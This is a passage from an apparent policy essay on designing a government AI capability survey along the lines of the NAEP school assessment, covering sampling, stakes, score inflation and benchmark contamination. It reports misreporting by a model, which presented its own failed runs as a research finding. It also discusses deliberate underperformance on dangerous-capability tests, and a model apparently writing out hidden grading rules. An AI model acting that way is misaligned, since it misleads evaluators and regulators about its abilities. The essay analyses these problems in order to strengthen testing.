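| 6 models, all ten blocks | 6 | 20 |
| 22 models, all ten blocks | 22 | 10 |

The third row shows that six models are too few to estimate an item's difficulty, even if each model answers every item. But the government would hardly need the estimate in that case. NAEP uses IRT because its pupils answer different questions. A model does not get tired, so it can answer all 150 questions, and once every model has taken the same test, the percentage correct is a fair comparison.

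The original reason for matrix sampling therefore disappears, but sampling could still save money. Running the models is fairly cheap. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, a blog post by a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, gives costs from $0.40 a task for DeepSeek V4 to $7.22 for Claude Opus 4.7. Even at the higher price, six models could attempt all 150 items for about $6,500. Marking costs more if people have to do it. If an expert needed three hours to mark each answer, marking all 900 answers would take 2,700 hours. Giving each model only two blocks would reduce that to 540 hours.

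Cutting the marking to a fifth in this way would make comparisons between models much less precise. If two models each get about 60 percent right on separate sets of 30 items, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 12.6 points. If both take all 150 items, and their results on the same item have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 4.0 points, about a third as large.

Dividing the items also helps with security, since a developer that runs its model on its own computers can record every question the model receives. With two blocks per model, each developer would see only 30 items, though the six together would see all 150. The government could get the same protection more simply by giving every model the same 30 items this year and a different 30 next year. That would leave 120 items unseen after the first round, and every comparison within a year would use identical questions.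 The gap between two models would have a standard error of 8.9 points instead of 12.6, still too large to separate close rivals. For short questions that computers can mark, the government should write a much larger pool and use several hundred items each year.

### Using IRT to study AI benchmarks

A government could score its test without IRT, but IRT is useful for checking the questions. Keller and colleagues applied a related method, the generalized linear mixed model, to the answers of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. Like IRT, it estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. It treats the questions as a random draw from a larger set and uses information about all of them to make the estimate for each one more stable, which helps when there are only 22 test takers.

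The writers of one of the benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, labelled its science questions as hard undergraduate, hard graduate or expert level. The typical question at each level was about equally difficult for the 22 models, although chemistry questions were harder than those in physics and biology. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the writers misjudged the difficulty even for people. Either way, a government could not rely on experts to predict which items would challenge a model. It would have to try the items out on models, as NAEP does on pupils.

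The government could run those trials with open-weight models on its own computers, so that no developer saw the items. This would work for most items but not the hardest ones. By the formula above, a model with an ability of −1 has about a 1 percent chance on an item with a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1.5. If every trial model fails an item, the testers learn that it is hard, but not whether the best closed model has a good chance of solving it or whether the item is faulty.

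The mixed model also produced the narrowest margins of error when the researchers estimated accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. Some pairs of AI models differed clearly on the benchmark's questions but not on the larger set, so the apparent lead might disappear with new questions. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions about the data, and analysts can check only some of them. A public survey might do better to publish the plain percentages with wider margins and put the modelling in a technical appendix.

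In *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, Stanford's AI measurement group (AIMS) set the harder problem of predicting whether a model got a question right without running the model on it. The competition accepted entries from September to November 2026. Teams wrote programs that estimate the probability that a given AI system answered a given question correctly. The organisers have recorded the answers but never released them, and the questions are not in the training data they supply. Each program is tested on up to 1,000 of these answers and receives a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and a program that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. If a system has an 82 percent chance of answering each question correctly, even a forecaster who knows that probability would average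 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.15.

If such predictions became accurate enough, testers could give a model a few dozen items and estimate its results on thousands of others, which would save a great deal of marking. But the predictions are based on how earlier systems behaved, and a survey of frontier models is most valuable when a new model does something earlier ones could not. The government could use predictions to choose which items to give, but should publish only the results it has observed.

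In the competition, Stanford AIMS counts a model as a new test taker whenever its scaffold or reasoning setting changes. Six models with two scaffolds and three reasoning settings would count as 36 test takers. This doesn't solve the shortage of models, because IRT normally assumes that test takers are independent, and 36 versions of six models are not. If their results on each item had a correlation of 0.5, Kish's formula would give a design effect of 18.5, so the 36 would provide about as much information as two independent test takers.

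Models from different companies are not fully independent either. Developers train on much of the same internet text, and some also train on the output of other models. When two models from different developers failed the same task in Toloka's tests, they shared at least one specific error 71 percent of the time, against a baseline of 30 percent. All the tasks involved applying company policies, and Toloka has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that its data might fix, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But shared training material makes some overlap likely, and an item that all six models fail may reflect one common weakness rather than six independent ones.

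The statistical models described so far also assume that a single number can represent ability. If that were true of AI, the stronger of two systems would be ahead in every field, apart from chance. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where it trails a system that it beats overall. Kan and colleagues found a similar pattern in its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first on GDPx overall but did badly at software engineering.

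NAEP deals with this by using more than one scale for some subjects, with the number depending on the framework. An AI survey could also report each domain separately, but it would need more items. If 150 items were spread evenly over five domains, the score of a model that got 60 percent right would have a standard error of 4.0 points on the whole test and 8.9 points in each domain.

### What a benchmark score misses about real work

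Even separate scales would not help if the items left out part of the work. Epoch AI has tested for this by giving models tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marking the output by the standards it applies to its employees. Mantell and Stewart say that Epoch AI gave 11 tasks to six models in the first round, in October 2026. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65 percent of the points on the marking guides. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs in its experiment could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

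Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. An employer who relied on the index would have had no reason to prefer either model.

The most likely explanation is that most benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks meant to represent paid work and judged even those tasks too self-contained to show that a model could take over a whole job. In the October round, Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgment. Two models that do equally well on tidy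 tasks could easily differ on the rest.

The 17-point gap is imprecise. If the November round had 11 tasks, like the October one, and scores typically varied by 25 points from task to task, the gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points (again with a correlation of 0.5). The true difference could then be anywhere from 2 to 32 points. The tasks also come from a single research organisation, and the two models might rank differently on tasks from a law firm or a factory. So the study is good evidence that a benchmark index can miss differences that matter at work, but weak evidence about how large those differences usually are.

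A government framework should therefore reserve a fixed share of the test for long, messy tasks from many workplaces, and report results on them separately from results on the short questions. People would have to do much of the marking, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The report should give both a model's average mark and the share of tasks it completed to an acceptable standard. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, but none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task.

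## Keeping the stakes low

Even a well-written test can give misleading results if the people being tested have a lot to gain from a particular score. The law keeps NAEP's stakes low, but a similar law for AI would not bind customers or investors, and officials would struggle to ignore a model their own test had shown to be dangerous. A government test could still be a useful check on the scores developers publish, because its stakes would only have to be lower than those of the published scores.

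### What the law forbids

Section 9622 of Title 20 of the U.S. Code bars federal officials and their agents from using NAEP questions or data to rank, compare or otherwise evaluate individual pupils or teachers, or to reward or punish pupils, teachers, schools or school districts. It also bars them from using NAEP to influence what states and districts teach, including textbooks and lesson plans.

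The law does not forbid comparing states, and its instructions for reviewing NAEP mention data that compare states with one another and with the nation. The law lists those whom federal officials may not reward or punish, and states are not on the list. The ban covers only federal agents, so a governor can campaign on the state's results and a newspaper can print a ranking.

Since the No Child Left Behind Act, states have had to take part in NAEP's reading and mathematics tests every two years to receive Title I, a major federal grant for schools. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025) describes NAEP as "low-stakes, but not no-stakes".

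If an AI developer is most like a school district, a law modeled on NAEP's would let the government publish each developer's score but forbid it from fining a developer or denying it a contract because of that score.

### How stakes inflated scores in Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

A test covers only a sample of a subject. If teachers can predict the sample, they can raise scores without improving pupils' grasp of the subject as a whole. Ho and Polikoff describe two ways of doing this. In reallocation, teachers spend more time on the topics that usually appear in the test and less on the others. In coaching, they teach tricks that are not part of the subject, such as crossing out the obviously wrong options in a multiple-choice question. Both cause score inflation, a rise in scores larger than the rise in ability.

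Researchers look for inflation by comparing the gain on a high-stakes test with the gain on a low-stakes test of the same subject. The two tests use different scales, so they divide each gain by the standard deviation of pupils' scores.

In an early case, RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, by Koretz and Barron, examined how far the large gains on Kentucky's state test (KIRIS) reflected real learning. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS but slipped slightly on NAEP. In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

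NAEP did later show Kentucky's fourth-graders reading better in 1998 than in 1994. Critics suspected that the state had left more pupils with disabilities out of the test, but Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reported that the gain remained after a researcher adjusted for this. Kentucky's pupils may well have benefited in the end, but KIRIS showed a big improvement in reading before NAEP showed any.

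*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared NAEP results with those from Texas's own test, the TAAS. Pupils had to pass the TAAS to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. From 1994 to 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the TAAS, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 to 0.15, not much different from the country as a whole. A gain of 0.49 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 69th, and a gain of 0.15 only to the 56th.

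The tests also showed different gaps between white and Black pupils. By 1998 the gap was about half as large on the TAAS as on NAEP. It had been shrinking on the TAAS and growing slightly on NAEP.

Klein and colleagues thought narrow preparation was a plausible cause but could not prove it. Texas released the questions after each test, and the next year's questions looked much the same. Some of the improvement was real, since Texas fourth-graders also gained much more than the national average on NAEP in mathematics.

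Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools and found almost no correlation (0.02) between a school's average TAAS mathematics score and its average on a different mathematics test. This part of the study is more doubtful, because Lorence's *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited*, which used data on all eligible Texas pupils, found moderate to high correlations between the TAAS and another test. So the TAAS was probably better at telling strong pupils from weak ones than the results from the 20 schools suggested. But a test can do that well and still exaggerate progress if most schools prepare for it a little harder each year.

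*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) identified which questions had produced the gains in Chicago. From 1996–97, pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. The city put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils met national norms in reading, and staff at those schools could lose their jobs. By 2000, mathematics scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than earlier trends and pupils' backgrounds predicted, and reading scores about 0.2 higher. Other large midwestern cities had no such rise.

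Chicago's pupils also took a state test, the IGAP, which had no such consequences. Their IGAP scores were improving too, but in most grades the improvement began before the new policy and did not speed up afterwards.

The city had used one version of the Iowa test both before and after the change, so Jacob could compare answers to identical questions. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, but by 1.7 points on harder ones such as estimation and word problems. In reading, the share rose by 3.6 points in the first fifth of the test and by 6.7 points in the last fifth, probably because fewer pupils gave up before the end. Schools also increased the share of pupils in special education by 14 to 24 percent, depending on the grade, and many of those pupils' scores did not count.

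Jacob did not conclude that the gains were worthless. In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, he pointed out that Chicago's scores improved by about the same amount on both tests over the whole decade. The tests covered somewhat different skills, and pupils may have stopped trying on the IGAP once it no longer mattered. A child who learns to add fractions because they are on the test has still gained a skill. Similarly, a model tuned to a mathematics benchmark may be better at that kind of problem but not at mathematics in general.

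Ho and Polikoff report similar comparisons from other states, shown here beside the Texas reading scores. All gains are in standard deviations.

| Place, subject and period | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, grade 4 reading, 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| New York, grade 8 mathematics, 2005–09 | more than 0.5 | less than 0.1 |
| 26 states, 2003–05 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
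| Four states, mathematics, 1992–2003, per year | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Four states, reading, 1992–2003, per year | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The NAEP gain is never much more than half the gain on the state test. Inflation may not explain all of the difference, which could also appear if weaker pupils began to avoid the state test or if pupils began to try harder on it. But the pattern recurs in so many places, and so closely matches what teachers say they do, that stakes almost certainly distort scores, though how much is less certain.

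### NAEP as a check on other tests

Comparisons like these have made NAEP an audit test, which researchers use to check whether gains on another test are real. It suits this purpose because teachers have no incentive to narrow their lessons to what a low-stakes test covers, as *Do High-Stakes Tests Improve Learning?* explains in Issues in Science and Technology. According to Education Next, the inflated gains in Kentucky and Texas are one reason No Child Left Behind required states to consider NAEP results alongside their own.

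An audit test has to cover roughly the same subject as the test it checks. If Texas had taught mathematics that NAEP did not cover, pupils could have made real progress without raising their NAEP scores. So Klein and colleagues treat a gap between the state and NAEP trends as a warning about the state test, not as proof against it.

The conditions of the audit test also have to stay much the same from year to year. If pupils always tried a little less than their hardest on NAEP, every year's score would be too low, but the gains would be about right. If their effort fell each year, NAEP would understate their progress, and real gains on a state test would look inflated.

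### What low stakes cost

Pupils seem to hold back on NAEP. In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Monetary Incentives on Performance*, Braun, Kirsch and Yamamoto (2011) gave old NAEP reading questions to about 2,600 twelfth-graders in 59 schools in seven states. They randomly assigned the pupils in each school to three groups (Education Week, 2010). Pupils in the first group received no money, and those in the second received $20 each before starting. Those in the third received $5 at the start and could earn another $15 for each of two randomly chosen questions they answered correctly.

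The unpaid pupils averaged 289.2 points, according to a summary by the Fordham Institute. Those who received a flat $20 scored 3.4 points higher than the unpaid pupils, and those whose pay depended on their answers scored 5.5 points higher. Five points is about a quarter of the gap between Black and white twelfth-graders in NAEP reading. But the institute notes that low effort does not explain why twelfth-grade scores had stayed flat for decades. It could do so only if pupils' effort had steadily fallen while their learning increased.

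Weak effort is a bigger problem when comparing groups that differ in how hard they try. For *Measuring Success in Education* (2017), Gneezy, List and colleagues gave 25 mathematics questions from the PISA tests to 447 pupils in the United States and 280 in Shanghai. Just before the test, they handed some of the American pupils an envelope containing 25 one-dollar bills and told them they would lose a dollar for each wrong or missing answer. Pupils in Shanghai got a similar offer in Chinese currency. None of the pupils knew about the money in advance, so it could affect only their effort during the test.

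The money raised the American scores by 1.36 to 1.59 questions, or 0.20 to 0.23 standard deviations, and made no difference in Shanghai. Gneezy and colleagues estimated that if all American pupils had tried as hard in the 2012 PISA test, the United States would have ranked 19th in mathematics instead of 36th. That estimate is shaky because it relies on only two American schools. The published version, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019), added a fourth school in Shanghai but none in the United States.

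Other experiments have found smaller effects. CRESST (1997), a testing research center, tried several incentives on NAEP questions and found few significant differences, except among eighth-graders paid for each correct answer. *Monetary Incentives for Low Stakes Tests* found that payment did not improve performance. Money probably helps some pupils on some tests, so a low-stakes score is best read as a measure of how pupils perform when nobody gives them a special reason to try.

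The AI counterpart of a pupil's effort is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, and developers can put more or less into it. If nothing depends on the result, one company might lend the testers its best engineers while another gives them only a login and a user manual. The first company's model would then look better than it should in comparison, as Shanghai's pupils may have.

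### Whether a law could keep the stakes low for AI

The case for copying NAEP's law can be put as a short argument:

1. High stakes distort test scores.
2. A law can keep the stakes of a test low.
3. So an AI test that carries no legal penalties would give honest scores.

The evidence from schools supports the first premise, though it covers only inflated scores, since schools nearly always want higher ones. An AI developer wants a high score in programming, which helps sales, but may want a low score in biological weapons, because a high one could bring restrictions. An AI test could therefore exaggerate some capabilities and understate others.

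The second premise is much weaker. NAEP's stakes are low partly because of the law, but also because the people who could prepare for it have little to gain. A governor can boast about a good score, but can raise the score only by changing what happens in hundreds of schools. That takes years, whereas an AI developer might raise its model's score within weeks.

Publishing the results can by itself raise a test's stakes. Before 1996, according to Education Next, the IGAP was arguably the more important of Chicago's two tests. The test had no legal consequences, but local newspapers printed the results every year.

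AI developers have far more money at stake than a school whose scores are published in the local paper. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI services a year, and first place in an official ranking would bring in 1 percent more customers. First place would then be worth about $100 million a year in sales, which would pay for a great deal of test preparation. A company that never mentioned its own score would still be under pressure, because its rivals could mention it. The government could try to ban the use of scores in advertising, but American courts give truthful advertising considerable protection, and journalists would report the scores anyway.

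The government would also have trouble keeping its promise of low stakes. If its testers found that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the public would expect officials to act, whatever the law said about penalties. Under Executive Order 14409, a score already triggers consequences.

A law can remove official penalties but not the market's rewards, and it might not stay in force after a frightening result. Passing one therefore does not guarantee low stakes, though a government could still try to reduce them.

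### Delaying or combining the results

One way to keep the stakes low is to publish late. If the government released scores six months after testing, many of the models would already have successors, and few customers would choose a product because of its predecessor's score. NAEP already works somewhat like this. Ho and Polikoff cite research that classed its results as relatively hard to act on, because they arrive late and describe large groups.

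But a six-month delay is long for AI, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity by only about that much. By the time the government reported that a closed model could break into a certain kind of network, an open-weight model might be able to do the same. The figures would be useful to historians and labour economists, but not to people defending such networks. Officials could see the figures sooner, but then the test would have high stakes for any developer worried about how officials might react. Unpublished scores would also be valuable to investors, so the government would have to guard against leaks.

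The other option is to publish only combined figures, such as the highest score in each subject. People might still work out which developer led, but the company would have less to advertise, because it could say only that its model probably scored highest on a past official test. However, a hospital or a bank could not use the results to choose a product, and nobody outside government would know which company to question about a worrying score.

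Delaying results and combining them works better than doing either alone. An annual report with one figure per subject, six months old, would attract much less commercial interest than a live ranking of named models. It would also put little pressure on developers to improve. Ho and Polikoff cite early research finding that school report cards without consequences did less to raise achievement in American states than systems with rewards and penalties. A government that wants to push developers towards safer products would need another tool.

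### A wall between statisticians and regulators

Developers might cooperate more readily if the agency running the survey could not pass their scores to a regulator. The United States already has a law like this, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act. When a federal agency collects data under a pledge to use them only for statistics, the act forbids the agency to use the data to regulate or prosecute whoever supplied them.

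NAEP's law also forbids the agency and its contractors to keep records that contain pupils' names, so no regulator can demand a list of them. This safeguard would not work for six AI developers, because the testers would almost certainly remember which company's model came first, even without a record.

The wall's main weakness is that it conflicts with the duty to warn. Suppose the statisticians discover that a model can shut down part of a power grid. If the wall has no exceptions, they must keep quiet while the developer goes on selling the model. Hardly any legislature would accept that, and few statisticians would want to work under it. Therapists face a similar conflict, and many American states require them to break confidentiality if a patient seriously threatens somebody.

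An exception for serious danger would raise the stakes again, mostly for developers near the threshold. If the statisticians had to alert the regulator whenever a model completed half of the dangerous tasks, a developer whose model completed about 50 percent would have a strong reason to lower its score, while one at 5 percent would have little. Chicago's schools responded similarly to the probation rule. Jacob found that in sixth-grade mathematics, pupils in schools where fewer than 20 percent had been meeting national norms gained 0.159 standard deviations more than similar pupils in schools where over 40 percent had.

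The statisticians could also warn people without identifying the model. They could tell power companies that AI can now exploit a certain flaw, and privately tell the developer what its model had done. The power companies could fix the flaw and the developer could improve its safeguards before the public learned anything. But this only works if the potential victims can protect themselves. A power company can repair its software in a few weeks, but the public cannot do much about a new virus. For a threat like that, the statisticians would have to name the model to someone with the power to restrict it.

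A wall is therefore practical for capabilities such as translation, accounting and mathematics, where a high score is rarely an emergency. It is impractical for dangerous capabilities, because developers would not trust a wall with many exceptions and the public should not trust one with few.

### Separate tests for tracking and for decisions

Economist Derek Neal has proposed using two separate school tests. As Ho and Polikoff describe it, the first would stay largely the same from year to year to measure progress, and would have no direct consequences for teachers or schools. The second would have consequences, but because it would not have to measure change over time, its questions and format could change enough each year to make it hard for teachers to coach pupils for it. Klein and colleagues also recommended using one set of measures to judge pupils and another to judge teachers and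 schools.

For AI, the first test would be a survey of general capabilities, with delayed results and legal limits on how they could be used. The second would test individual models for dangerous capabilities, using new tasks each time, and a regulator would see the results immediately. Developers would know from the start that the second test had consequences, so the government would not have to make a promise it might break. The government would need other defences against developers that tried to score low.

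This arrangement costs more than a single test, and it provides no reliable trend for the capabilities that worry people most. If the dangerous tasks were all new this year, a rise in scores from 20 to 30 percent might mean only that this year's tasks were easier. The two subjects also overlap. A model that becomes much better at finding bugs in software has probably become better at attacking it, so security officials would read the survey for early warnings, and developers would know this. The government could reduce this problem by letting regulators use the survey as a reason to run the second test, but requiring that test's results before they restrict a model.

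Having two tests would not stop investors and customers from reading the survey, whatever its legal status. Still, this proposal gives up less than any of the others, because the duty to warn would fall mainly on the people who run the second test.

### Checking developers' own scores

Even with some commercial pressure, a government test could be used to audit the benchmark scores that developers announce with each new model, much as NAEP is used to check state test results. Those benchmark scores are the high-stakes results, like those of the TAAS in Texas. The government test would cover the same subjects with questions that the developers had not seen, and analysts would compare the gains on it with the gains on the benchmarks.

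Suppose a developer's new model scores 85 percent on a public mathematics benchmark, up from 70 for its old one, but only 64 percent on the government's test, up from 60. Over the same period, rival models gain 6 points on both tests, which suggests that the two tests are about equally easy to improve on. If each test has 400 questions, and the old and new models' results on the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 11-point difference between the developer's gains of 15 and 4 points has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The developer may have tuned the model to the benchmark, or the model may have improved at the kind of mathematics that the benchmark mostly tests.

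Researchers who study schools can divide each gain by the standard deviation of pupils' scores. Six AI models are too few to give a stable standard deviation, which is why the comparison with rivals matters. But if every developer tuned its models to the same benchmark, the rivals' gains would be inflated too, and analysts might wrongly conclude that the benchmark was easier to improve on.

A cheaper check would put the audit questions inside the benchmark. Ho and Polikoff describe a proposal by Koretz and Béguin for school tests that include two kinds of extra questions. Some cover parts of the subject that the test usually neglects, and others cover familiar material in an unfamiliar style. If pupils do well on the usual questions and badly on the extra ones, their teachers have probably been coaching them. Koretz and colleagues found the idea promising but hard to carry out, partly because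 the school tests had little room for more questions. An AI test has plenty of room, but someone independent would have to write the extra questions and keep them secret.

If the government's figures prove more trustworthy than the developers', investors will start to rely on them, and the survey will become the test that developers most want to do well on. Something similar happened in Chicago in 1996, when the Iowa test gained consequences and replaced the IGAP as the test that mattered more. A government could slow this down by publishing only how far benchmark gains in each subject exceed gains on its own test, and not the developers' scores on its test. Developers would then have no official score to advertise, but their customers would still learn how far to trust the scores they announce.

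## Stopping developers from gaming the test

Low stakes and secret questions have protected NAEP well, but a state can still raise its average by changing which pupils take part. AI developers could distort a government test in more ways than states can distort NAEP, and in some subjects they would rather score low than high. The best protection against inflated scores would be for the government to keep the questions secret and replace them often. This would not stop a developer from making its model underperform on purpose, which nobody has a reliable way to prevent.

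### How states can raise their averages on NAEP

In NAEP, schools can leave out pupils who have disabilities or are still learning English if those pupils could not take part even with help such as extra time. These pupils tend to score below average, so leaving out more of them may raise a state's score, according to NAEP's *Investigating the Potential Effects of Exclusion Rates on Assessment Results*. In 2009, states left out between 1 and 11 percent of fourth-graders from the reading test.

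If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 35 points, leaving out the weakest 11 percent of pupils raises the average by 7.4 points, while leaving out the weakest 1 percent raises it by 0.9, a difference of 6.5 points. The real effect on the gap between those states was smaller, because schools do not leave out exactly the pupils who would have scored lowest. But even a third of that 6.5-point difference would be twice the standard error of a typical state's average.

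In 2010 the Governing Board called on states to minimize exclusions and include 95 percent of pupils, as K-12 Dive reported. By 2017 no state excluded more than 4 percent, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Evolution of Inclusion in NAEP*. Publicity may have helped. When Maryland stood out for its high exclusion rate, an advocate for children with learning disabilities called it a "red flag" and the state's school superintendent promised a review, according to PBS's *Eyebrows raise over Maryland's national test scores*.

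The effect of making pupils repeat a year is more controversial. Since 2015, Mississippi has held back third-graders who fail a reading test. The state ranked 49th in fourth-grade reading on NAEP in 2013 and tied for 8th in 2024. *On education miracles in general (and those in Mississippi in particular)* (Wainer, Grabovsky and Robinson, 2026) attributes most of the rise to this rule, because it keeps the weakest readers out of the grade that NAEP tests. In the three school years the paper lists, Mississippi held back 7 to 10 percent of third-graders. Removing the lowest 9.6 percent of a bell curve raises the average by 0.19 standard deviations. The paper estimates the effect at 0.25 standard deviations or more (about 9 points), apparently because schools hold pupils back in earlier grades too.

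That calculation fits only the first year of the rule. Afterwards, pupils who repeated third grade reach fourth grade a year late and can take NAEP. In a typical group of 100, nine pupils have been held back, but nine held back the year before have taken their places. If the extra year raised those pupils' scores by 12 points, the group's average would rise by 9 percent of 12, or 1.1 points. Camilli (2026), in *NEPC Review*, makes the same objection and estimates the effect at 1.07 points. He thinks factors unrelated to better reading instruction explain perhaps a quarter to a third of a total gain of five to eight points.

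Mississippi's eighth-graders tied for 42nd in reading in 2024, which Wainer and colleagues regard as further proof that the gains were an illusion. But a state can rank low and still have improved. Noah Spencer, whose 2024 study credited the reforms, replied in *Last post on the estimated effects of Mississippi school reforms* (2026) that a quick analysis showed gains in eighth grade too, though he was wary of post-pandemic results.

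Camilli found that, compared with Louisiana, Mississippi's weak readers (those at the 10th percentile) gained 10.6 points between 2013 and 2019, while its strong readers (at the 90th) gained only 0.9. Either holding pupils back or giving weak readers extra teaching could explain this pattern, since both would mostly affect the bottom of the range. Still, most of the improvement is probably real. Excluding pupils from the test is a more worrying loophole than holding them back, because a pupil who repeats a year takes the test later, while NAEP never gets a score for an excluded pupil.

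### Why a developer would prepare when a school does not

NAEP selects about 100 elementary schools in a state, so in a state with 1,000, an average school has about a 1 in 10 chance of being selected. If its principal spent weeks on NAEP preparation and raised pupils' scores by 10 points, the state's average would rise by about a tenth of a point if the school were selected. Nobody outside the school would know it was responsible. The principal would also have to guess what was on the test and repeat the preparation for the next year's pupils.

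If a survey covers every frontier developer, each developer knows that it will take part and that it will get full credit for any increase in its score. It also has to train a model only once, because every copy of the model will have the same training.

### Training on the test

The simplest way to raise a score is to train the model on the test's own questions. This can happen by accident, since developers collect much of their training data from the internet, where copies of popular benchmarks are widespread. A developer can also train a model on questions that resemble those in the test, which is closer to the coaching that inflated school scores.

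*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence of contamination. In November, the study examined four base models, which developers have not yet trained to behave as assistants. It gave each model some solved examples and a question from one of 20 public benchmarks, then let the model keep writing after it answered. A base model normally continues by making up more questions in the same style. Some of these models instead wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. Baidu's model even reproduced a misspelling of "example" from a programming problem.

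The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer. They then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong.

| Base model | Share of HumanEval (a programming test) leaked | Average score on all benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
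| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Baidu's model fell from first place to last. The adjusted score is not a fair estimate of the model's ability, since it would surely have answered some of the leaked questions correctly without seeing them. On HumanEval the adjustment cuts its score from 100 percent to under 4, which is absurdly low. But the strict rule also misses any question that a model has memorised in slightly different words. The study does show that Baidu's model had seen much more of the tests than two of its rivals, whether or not anyone at Baidu intended it.

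The same researchers looked for signs of preparation in finished models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded 83.8 percent of the time on 89 programming tasks, but only 68.0 percent of the time when the tasks had slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, so over-preparation may not fully explain the drops.

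Kimi K3.1 Pro's output also appeared to include marking rules that nobody had given the model. One task was to write a harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions didn't specify how high or low each voice could go, but the model's output stated all four ranges that the hidden marking program checked. A good music student might have guessed those ranges, but an automatic judge found apparent hidden rules in the model's output on 9 of its 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Better guessing is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

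### Comparing old questions with fresh ones

A government could detect contamination by comparing a model's scores on old and new questions. Suppose 10 percent of a 500-item test has leaked to a developer whose model gets 60 percent of unfamiliar items and 95 percent of leaked items right. On average, it would answer 270 of the 450 unfamiliar items and 47.5 of the 50 leaked ones correctly, for a score of 63.5 percent. On 500 new items of the same difficulty, it would score 60 percent.

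The 3.5-point gap is real, but the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points, so the testers could not distinguish the gap from chance. They would need about 1,500 old items and 1,500 fresh ones for a gap of that size to be twice its standard error. If half of the old items had leaked, the model would score 77.5 percent on them, and 500 items of each kind would be more than enough to detect the gap.

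Testers can do much better if they know which items might have leaked. Comparing the 50 suspect items with the other 450 gives a gap of 35 points with a standard error of 3.9, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. So the government should record which developers have received which items and when. The damage would depend on which items leak. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy questions are more likely to turn up in training data than hard ones. If the model would have got 90 percent of the 50 leaked items right anyway, the leak adds only half a point to its overall score.

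Old questions may also be easier than new ones. *CoEval* (2026) includes an experiment that separates this effect from memorisation. Researchers first tested a tiny model, which got 62.5 percent of 200 old, public science questions right and 53 percent of 100 fresh ones, so the old questions were about 10 points easier for it. They then trained it until it had memorised the old questions. It got all of those right, but only 74 percent of the fresh ones. Memorisation therefore explains about 16 points of the 26-point gap. GPT-4o mini, a much stronger model, scored 84.5 percent on the old questions and 81 percent on the fresh ones, so it ranked below the trained tiny model on the old questions despite beating it on the fresh ones.

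A government cannot usually test a developer's model before and after a leak, but it can use other developers' models to judge whether the old items are easier than new ones. It should also write new items instead of rewording old ones. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared original, reworded and newly written questions, using results from 47 public models and 74 that researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the original questions raised scores on them by about 19 percentage points relative to the reworded ones. This comparison did not catch models that had trained on the reworded questions, but those models scored about 33 points higher on the reworded questions than on new ones.

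Contamination made little difference to the ranking of the 47 public models. The correlation between rankings on the original and the reworded questions was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. These were older models, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, and were probably about equally contaminated. Baidu's model was far more contaminated than its rivals, which is why its rank changed so much. Equal contamination would still be harmful in a survey meant to track progress, however. If it raised every developer's score by 10 points, the trend would overstate progress even though the ranking was correct.

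### Entering many models, or a special one

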